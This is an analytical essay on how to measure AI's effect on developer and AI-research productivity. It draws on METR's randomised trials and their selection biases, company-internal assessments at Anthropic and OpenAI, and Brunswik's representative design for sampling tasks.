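*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar tasks) in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

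Each developer listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

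By chance, the issues on which METR allowed AI were slightly harder than those on which it did not, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw average times differed by 34%, and the 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the forecasts.

The developers' knowledge of their own projects probably explains part of the slowdown. AI slowed them more on the kinds of issue they knew best, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial also took place in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. Even for the models of the time, 16 developers is a small sample. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied from trial to trial as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The 95% range is from 55% less time with AI to 193% more.

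### Which issues entered the first trial

METR asked for issues that would take no more than two hours, and asked developers to split up larger ones where possible. One developer said the tasks were the usual ones, but "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out work other than resolving issues, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

Becker and colleagues think these rules may have produced issues better defined than the developers' normal work. Clearer tasks would probably raise an AI system's score on a benchmark, but their effect on uplift is harder to predict because they are also easier for people working without AI.

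Suppose a vague task takes a developer ten hours alone and eight with AI, a saving of 20%. If a clear specification cuts those times to six hours and three, the saving rises to 50%. If it cuts both to four hours, the saving disappears. Becker and colleagues therefore could not say whether their task rules made AI look more or less useful.

Some participants also selected tasks themselves. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If developers are right about where AI helps most, this kind of selection leads a trial to underestimate AI's benefit. The problem became much more serious in METR's next trial.

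### The tasks developers kept back

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects than before. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable and that METR would redesign the study.

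Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, although they would have chosen their own tasks and received $50 an hour. METR (2026) thinks that cutting the pay from $150 an hour made the selection bias worse, but that the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

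The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is consistent with this, but it compares all 16 original developers with the ten who were willing to come back.

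METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld tasks, but nobody recorded what share of the work those tasks made up, so the size of the bias is unknown.

A rough calculation indicates the scale. Suppose 40% of developers withheld a third of their work, measured in the hours it would take without AI, so that about 13% of all work was missing, and AI saved 4% of the time on the rest. If AI halved the time on the missing work, the true saving would be 10%. If it cut that time by 90%, as in the example of two hours instead of 20, the true saving would be about 15%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gets a similar result with a different method. It estimates the overall speed-up in METR's data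 at 6%, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

This selection bias gets worse as AI improves. If developers correctly predict how much time AI will save them, and withhold every task where it would save more than half, the trial can never show a saving above 50%, however good the AI becomes. Measured uplift could even fall while true uplift rises, because with each new model, there are more tasks that developers won't do by hand.

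### Problems after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This damages the comparison more than withholding tasks before assignment does, because the two groups no longer contain the same mix of tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that were slowest to do without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

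Developers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

Another problem is that people take on different work when they have AI. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that the three can differ widely. Suppose a developer without AI would spend a 40-hour week fixing bugs. With AI, the developer spends 20 hours on the bugs, which AI doesn't help with, and 20 hours building tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Uplift on the old tasks is 1, meaning no speed-up. Uplift on the new mix of tasks is 3, because the 40 hours of work would have taken 120 without AI. Uplift in value is probably somewhere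 in between, since the developer didn't think the tools were worth 100 hours.

One bias may work in the opposite direction, inflating the measured speed-up. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers were before they had it. In its example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If AI cuts that to four hours, a trial today would show a fivefold speed-up, although the work is only twice as fast as in 2024. METR's estimate is therefore not a safe lower bound on how much faster programming has become since people started using AI.

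### One task for everyone

Giving every participant the same task prevents them from choosing what to work on. In an early trial of this kind, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. Comparing this result with METR's 19% slowdown can't isolate the effect of the choice of task, because the developers and AI tools were different too.

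METR returned to this design in its November 2026 pilot. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part.

People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is the 1.8-fold speed-up mentioned earlier. This figure compares how long people worked, not how fast their scripts ran. Optimisation often brings large gains early and small ones later, so a script that is only slightly faster after eight hours can correspond to hours of saved work.

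The figure also compares two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. If people without AI would have needed 24 hours to reach the same level, Fable 5 made this job about 5.5 times as fast. If they would have needed eight hours, Opus 4.6 didn't speed it up at all and Fable 5 made it 1.8 times as fast.

When a trial uses a fixed task, the designer alone chooses what is tested. METR chose a job that fits into a working day and has a result that a program can measure. The researcher doesn't have to decide what to study or whether a result matters. AI companies can train their models on work like this, so the gap between an older and a newer model is probably wider here than on less verifiable research. More participants would make the estimate for this script more precise, but would provide no information about any other task.

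### Comparing the remedies

The February update lists several ways to replace the old design. Each leaves a different problem.

| Remedy | Effect on task selection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trials with higher pay | Developers have less reason to withhold tasks | Long projects don't fit |
| A fixed task | Participants can't choose | The designer's choice decides the result |
| Randomising people instead of tasks | Nobody gains by withholding a single task | Keen AI users may refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |
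| Questionnaires | Answers can cover all of a person's work | People misjudge their own speed |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to submit tasks | There is no randomised comparison |

Questionnaires give much larger estimates than the trials. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work from using AI was between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR doubts that the effect is that large, and the developers in its first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

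Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of social scientists rather than AI researchers. In the trial, 400 randomly chosen researchers received two months of access to Claude Code, a coding agent. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

These outcomes cover a researcher's whole output, so nobody could change the result by withholding a task. A trial that timed only data analysis might have found a large saving and missed that researchers produced no more papers. However, six months is a short time to finish a paper, and the two groups used AI at similar rates. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group.

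Anthropic selected the people in this trial, recruiting only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. It followed about 250 existing users separately. The existing users produced more research than the non-adopters, but they had chosen to adopt the agents, so they may have been more productive anyway. The trial therefore can't show how much AI helps its heaviest users, who matter most for a claim about AI companies.

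With a larger set of fixed tasks, estimates would depend less on any one task. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people with the latest AI on about 50 tasks and comparing the results with estimates of how long each task would take without AI. If the tasks took an hour each on average, this would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in a field such as AI research. The tasks would not all have to be verifiable. Researchers could then weight the results to match the mix of tasks in real work, but weighting can't supply results for kinds of work that the set leaves out.

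## Records and assessments from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their staff's daily research as it happens, including running experiments, merging code and handing jobs to agents. Nobody chose this work to suit an automatic scorer. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI published figures on its own research. Task selection still affects both, in ways that are not obvious at first.

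### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on October 29, 2026, and together worked as many hours as two or three full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

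METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying range of 1.3 to 3 as the values that would not surprise METR. The range is not a formal confidence interval.

The main published evidence of faster research is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the index is built from benchmarks, this evidence is subject to all the filters that determine which tasks benchmarks include.

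METR compared two rates of progress, not two levels, so a constant bias in the benchmarks would matter little, but a bias that grew after October 2025 would affect the result. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without any extra research effort. Since this kind of training favours verifiable tasks, a company that relies on it more should see its benchmark index rise faster than its models' ability at other work. Epoch AI found evidence that AI progress accelerated after the first reasoning models in 2024, but it similarly cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

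The result also depends on how METR analysed the index. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further progress harder to measure.

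Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models rule out that reading, but they don't remove the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a jump doesn't repeat every year.

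### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

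Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). By the same calculation, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains this in three steps:

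- Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
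- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold uplift, with substantially more or less plausible.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold uplift, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR's first trial of developers showed that self-reports are weak confirmation. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, questions an earlier claim of a fourfold gain in productivity. The literal claim is that AI helps as much as it would help if employees did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings.

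Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models still imply that coding agents at least double what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

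Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code, with everything else unchanged. Eight times the code would double output if all of it were useful. If half were padding, there would be only four times as much useful code, and output would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's figures cover research tasks inside the company rather than benchmark problems. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both the success rates and the times humans would need for the tasks are estimates.

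These four numbers allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, logistic curves through the success rates reach 50% at about 50 minutes for March and a little over two hours for October. The time horizon would then double about every five months. At lower success rates, where the curves need less extrapolation, the doubling time is between three and four months.

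The trend is therefore similar to the one METR found on verifiable tasks, where horizons double about every 3.6 months, but the horizons themselves are far shorter. Faisal reports a horizon of one 40-hour working week for recent models, about 18 times the two-hour horizon on OpenAI's tasks. This gap is one of the few available indications of how much tidy tasks might overstate ability on real research.

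Some of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR's times come mostly from people new to the code, who were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers in METR's small check. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, and the same ratio applies to long tasks, this could explain much or all of the gap. If newcomers lose only an hour or two at the start, it explains very little. The two sets of results may also cover different models, and an OpenAI researcher might step in to save time on a task the agent would eventually have finished.

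The meaning of the 46% also depends on how tasks entered OpenAI's sample. If OpenAI counted jobs that researchers had chosen to give to agents, the sample would tend to leave out jobs that agents were likely to fail, which would raise the success rate. But as agents improved, researchers would probably hand over harder jobs, so changes in the rate would understate progress. A random sample of all research tasks, graded by people who hadn't built the agents, would avoid these problems.

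Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, a kind of work that benchmarks mostly omit. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, although programs can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. These results don't divide neatly into success on verifiable tasks and failure on messy ones. Size and complexity may matter more than verifiability here, or the checks may just be shorter tasks.

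Such large differences make any overall average sensitive to the mix of work. If half of a researcher's tasks were training-run checks and half were inference code, agents would succeed on 52% of them. If one task in five were a check and the rest were inference code, they would succeed on 36%.

### Forecasts that were too low

METR's estimate surprised people who follow this subject closely. Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast less than three months earlier. Even in its most aggressive version, coauthor Daniel Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

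Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

The forecasters seem to have gone wrong in converting AI ability into research speed, though their preliminary search for the cause reached no strong conclusion. They had not ignored benchmarks, since some of them also wrote *AI 2027*, which extended the time-horizon trend.

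Some people who discounted benchmarks also appear to have expected too little of AI. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers about the following five years. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two thought AI that could pass the engineering tests Owen described, but not handle harder, more open-ended tasks, would have little value for automating AI research. METR's assessment is evidence against that view, because research at Anthropic seems to have sped up while agents still fail at open-ended work.

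These forecasts were too low only if METR is roughly right. The forecasters who have changed their minds since November did so largely because of the same redacted assessment, so their agreement with METR isn't independent evidence that METR is right.

### Failed papers and faster research

In the shadow evaluations, agents worked alone for six days and wrote papers that experts rejected. Yet a company that makes such agents seems to be progressing twice as fast as before. This may be partly because most research time goes into engineering, which agents do well.

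The eight researchers Owen interviewed considered hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that these take much less time than coding and debugging, even for senior staff. Owen's sample tests for AI were to put a more efficient attention mechanism into an existing model and to fix a bug in GPU code. Six of the eight thought that AI able to do such tasks without help would automate a substantial part of their working hours, perhaps half.

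If engineering takes up half of a researcher's time, automating it would at most double that researcher's speed, by Amdahl's law. That is probably not enough to double overall progress, which in Cotra's calculation takes a fourfold to ninefold labour uplift, equivalent to AI saving between 75% and 89% of working hours. To reach that uplift, either engineering would have to fill nearly all of a researcher's time, or researchers would have to use automated engineering to run many useful experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

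The numbers are much easier to reconcile at the bottom of METR's range, where AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2. By Cotra's method, this requires a labour uplift of 1.4 to 2, which AI could provide by saving 30% to 50% of working hours. Agents that only do engineering could plausibly save that much.

People at a company can also supply the judgment that agents lack. The TabPFN agent spent more than a hundred hours on an approach that wasn't working. An experienced researcher who looked at its results once a day might have redirected it within minutes. So faster research at Anthropic doesn't imply that its models could have written a good paper alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

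Stronger models and larger budgets probably contribute too. Anthropic had unreleased models that outsiders couldn't test. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while each agent in the original shadow evaluations had about $500 a day in API credit. But METR's finding about the limits of autonomous work came from inside Anthropic, so better models alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

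The acceleration estimate could also be too high, for the reasons given above. In the most plausible account, which combines several of these factors, agents do a large and growing share of the engineering, people choose the direction, and progress has sped up, though perhaps by less than a factor of two outside well-specified tasks. Repeating the shadow evaluations with a researcher advising each agent for half an hour a day could test this. If the papers became much better, the agents' lack of judgment would be the main obstacle, and their low scores when working alone would be a poor guide to how much they speed up research.

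Davidson also argues that if extra AI labour caused the doubling, the strongest bottleneck views must be wrong, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented so large a gain. A shortage could still slow progress later. In a revised version of the essay, Davidson leaves open whether the speed-up comes from better coding help, better research ability or something else.

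### No second Anthropic

METR compared Anthropic with its own past because it couldn't compare it with an identical company that had no AI. Anything else that changed after October 2025 might therefore have contributed to the speed-up. Other AI developers are not a good control group because they also use AI in their research.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because METR had to leave out a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The omitted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

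Selective disclosure can also make AI look less powerful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A factor of two has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to describe the speed-up as smaller than that.

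Bot Mutiny describes other limits on METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. OpenAI's figures have had less outside scrutiny, since the company chose, measured and published them itself.

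Regular reporting of the same measures would leave companies less room to choose what to disclose. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some for companies to track themselves and others for governments to collect confidentially. Outside groups could estimate two of them, researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power, from public sources. Several of the metrics don't require anyone to choose test tasks:

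| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending on capital | Whether computing replaces salaries | A larger training run raises it without any automation |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | Companies may hire more people if AI makes each one more productive |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people have stopped doing | People may leave a task because priorities changed |
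| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still supply the judgment | A person may approve an AI's choice without examining it |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them tracks automation perfectly. OpenAI's November post already includes some similar measures, such as spending on agents relative to labour costs and how researchers divide their time. Detailed time records could also help people build better tests, since they would list the kinds of work researchers do and how many hours each takes.

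## Representative design: sampling tasks from the work itself

Psychologists ran into the problem of unrepresentative tasks decades before anyone tested AI systems. In the 1940s and 1950s, Egon Brunswik argued that laboratory experiments put people in situations too unlike the ones they normally meet. He proposed representative design, which means sampling the situations in a study from those to which researchers want to apply the results.

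### Many judges, few photographs

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, accused psychologists of a double standard. They sampled people carefully, because a result from one person may not hold for others, but hand-picked the situations in which they tested them.

His examples include studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a face. A 1918 study had 63 judges but photographs of only 12 children, and a 1927 study had 274 judges and 12 children. In the most extreme case, a newspaper reported that a crowd couldn't tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. A larger crowd would have made the result more reliable for those two men but provided no information about other railroad presidents.

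Brunswik thought that situations might need even more careful sampling than people, because people are probably more alike than situations are. Copies of one AI model are even more alike than people are, so running the same tasks more times can't replace adding more tasks.

### A student stopped at random moments

Brunswik applied his method to size constancy, the ability to judge an object's real size even though its image on the retina shrinks with distance. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks and stopped her at random intervals to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which the experimenter then measured (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*).

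This produced 174 situations. Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length she judged was at right angles to her line of sight, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between her estimates and the measured sizes. The correlation was so high partly because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Some of her estimates were still wrong by a factor of three or four.

Brunswik also used the sample to check some laboratory findings. In experiments with simple line drawings, people overestimate vertical lines compared with horizontal ones. The student's estimates of 25 vertical and 57 horizontal lengths showed no such illusion and even leaned slightly the other way, though these numbers are small. But her estimates fit Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to size. A representative sample can therefore confirm a laboratory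 result as well as cast doubt on it.

Brunswik studied only one student, which is an obvious weakness. He had the experimenter make estimates too, with nearly identical results, but that still makes only two people. Similarly, results from a study of one AI company's research tasks might not hold at another company, however well the study sampled the tasks.

### Realistic tasks and representative samples

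People often use the term "ecological validity" for how closely a study resembles real life. Dhami and colleagues regret this, because Brunswik used it more narrowly, for how well a cue predicts the thing it indicates. For example, objects higher up in a photograph tend to be further away, and one of Brunswik's students found a correlation of about 0.6 between height and real distance in a small preliminary sample.

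In this sense, a benchmark score has high ecological validity if the AI systems that score higher are also better at real research. The benchmark's tasks could still be very unrepresentative. If every system did 30 percentage points better on the benchmark than on real research, the scores would rank the systems perfectly but overstate how good each one is at research.

Making a task more realistic doesn't make it representative. During the Second World War, medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods using almost only the cues that come from having two eyes. The results correlated little with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing a plane. A simulated landing in clear weather would have been a more realistic test, but it would still have left out fog and crosswinds. Brunswik complained in 1955 that psychologists had little basis for telling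 whether an experiment was typical of real situations or a rare exception.

### How the choice of questions created overconfidence

The best evidence that task choice can create a finding comes from research on overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people answered questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They were usually overconfident. Psychologists blamed this on faulty thinking, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports one's first answer.

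In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting offered a different explanation. People answer such questions with rules that usually work, such as that the city with the busier airport is probably larger. Suppose this rule is right for 60 out of 100 pairs of cities, and someone who uses it is 60% confident each time. On randomly chosen pairs, this person's confidence matches their accuracy. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so they tend to choose pairs for which the rule fails, such as Atlanta and Baltimore, where Atlanta has the busier airport but Baltimore has more inhabitants. If a quiz contains 20 pairs for which the rule works and 20 for which it fails, the same person gets only 50% right and appears overconfident by ten percentage points.

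Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 80 students in West Germany which city was larger in every possible pair of 25 cities, drawn at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The students got 71.7% right and were 70.8% confident on average. On 50 general-knowledge questions, they got 52.9% right but were 66.7% confident. When the researchers picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were overconfident on those too, so the subject of the questions did not explain the difference.

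Peter Juslin independently got a similar result in Sweden. But the random questions were also easier. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that this alone could explain the difference, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this objection on 130 sets of results from earlier studies.

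| | Selected questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of results | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard questions of equal difficulty | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question but got fewer of the selected ones right. The last row compares 29 selected sets with 12 random ones, all hard, and people averaged 65% correct in both groups. Difficulty explains part of the overconfidence, since people were still overconfident by five points on hard questions drawn at random, but how researchers chose the questions also mattered. It may have mattered more than the table shows, because Juslin and colleagues counted questions as selected unless a study clearly described a random draw, so some of the selected sets may have been fairly representative.

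They attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to statistical artefacts. On a confidence scale that starts at 50%, for example, someone who gets half the questions right can be overconfident but not underconfident. When they corrected results from their own laboratory for two such artefacts, the link between difficulty and overconfidence almost disappeared.

Juslin had helped develop the theory that the review supports, and not everyone accepts it. Gideon Keren concluded in 1997 that several studies had found overconfidence even with questions carefully drawn at random. Still, the choice of questions seems to have produced much of the overconfidence that psychologists had taken for a general flaw in human thinking.

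Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgments of representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them found differences. In one of the six, 18 San Diego judges set bail in invented cases that combined four facts about the defendant in different ways. Three of the facts affected their decisions, but only one did when five of the judges set bail in 105 real cases.

### Epoch AI's list as a first sampling frame

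To apply Brunswik's method to AI research, testers need a sampling frame, and Epoch AI's list of research tasks could serve as a first one. It divides the work much more finely than O\*NET, the American jobs database. Its "Run" category alone has three parts, each with several tasks. The closest entry in O\*NET includes tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

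Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It made especially fine distinctions in work that requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. Splitting tasks this way helps with sampling, because if AI does about equally well on all the tasks under one heading, a few of them are enough to estimate its success on the rest.

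The list also includes the 0-to-5 automation ratings mentioned earlier. A rating of 1 means AI is occasionally useful, for example for looking something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task. At 3, it does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and expects it missed some tasks. It also warns that some tasks may disappear. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might communicate with each other in other ways.

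Even a complete list of this kind would be an incomplete sampling frame, because its entries are kinds of work, not individual tasks. A company might deal with hundreds of problems in its training runs each year, and a tester would still have to choose among them. Epoch AI's ratings also don't show how much time each kind of work takes.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of tasks within each category matters. Sun and colleagues used O\*NET and the related federal classification of occupations to define 55 fields of digital work. They collected 1,490 tasks, with at least one in every field, mostly from projects that experts had already completed. This coverage is much broader than that of most benchmarks. But the experts chose which projects to submit, and Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks with checkable results. In their guidelines, for example, they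 reject "design an RPG game with monsters" and suggest asking for a copy of an existing game instead. The benchmark therefore leaves out work within each field that requires someone to decide what would count as a good result.

### Drawing the sample

A tester could combine Epoch AI's list with a company's own records. If the claim is about the share of one company's research that agents can do, the target task population is everything its researchers worked on in, say, the past three months. The tester can use Epoch AI's headings to divide this work into strata, which are groups sampled separately so that none is left out.

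Within each stratum, the tester draws tasks at random from project records such as tickets, code changes and experiment logs. Nobody may swap a task for another because it is vague, long or broken. Records will miss some work, such as an idea that a researcher considered for an hour and dropped. To help capture such work, the tester can use Brunswik's method and message researchers at random moments to ask what they are working on.

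Sampling random moments also removes the need to weight tasks by length. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on ten one-hour tasks, all of which an agent could do, and 30 hours on one task that it couldn't. The agent can do 91% of the tasks, but they take up only 25% of the researcher's time. Sampling randomly from a list of tasks would give an estimate near 91%, unless the tester weighted each task by the hours it took. Sampling random moments would give an estimate near 25% without weighting, because a moment is 30 times as likely to fall in the long task as in any one of the short ones.

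For each task in the sample, the tester restores the code, data and messages as they were when the researcher started, and gives the agent the researcher's goal. A program scores the result if possible. Otherwise, experts in the field grade the agent's work alongside the researcher's, without knowing which is which. They also should not know how the project turned out, because a sensible decision can look foolish in hindsight.

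The tester then multiplies the success rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of researcher hours, and adds up the results. Here is a made-up example with only three strata:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Tasks drawn | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiment code | 50% | 50 | 80% |
| Monitoring training runs | 20% | 50 | 70% |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 30% | 50 | 20% |

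The overall estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 60%. If all tasks within a stratum count equally, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. A random sample of 150 tasks can therefore give a useful estimate, although it is smaller than METR's suite of 228.

Some tasks will be impossible to restore, perhaps because a data set no longer exists. The tester should count these rather than replace them. Suppose the 20% in the last row comes from eight successes on 40 tasks, because ten of the 50 were impossible to restore. The true rate for the 50 tasks is then between 16% and 36%, which puts the overall estimate between about 59% and 65%, before accounting for the margin of error.

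Very expensive tasks, such as experiments that occupy a large cluster for a month, can have a smaller chance of selection, as long as it isn't zero. If the tester draws one in ten of the cheap tasks and one in a hundred of the expensive ones, each expensive task drawn has to count ten times as much as each cheap one.

### A population that nobody has defined

The most basic objection is that nobody agrees on what AI research consists of, so there is no population to sample. Brunswik had the same difficulty, and Dhami and colleagues note that he admitted he had no precise definition of the situations his study of the student was supposed to represent. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his defence that the sample might not represent life perfectly but was more representative than any laboratory design could be.

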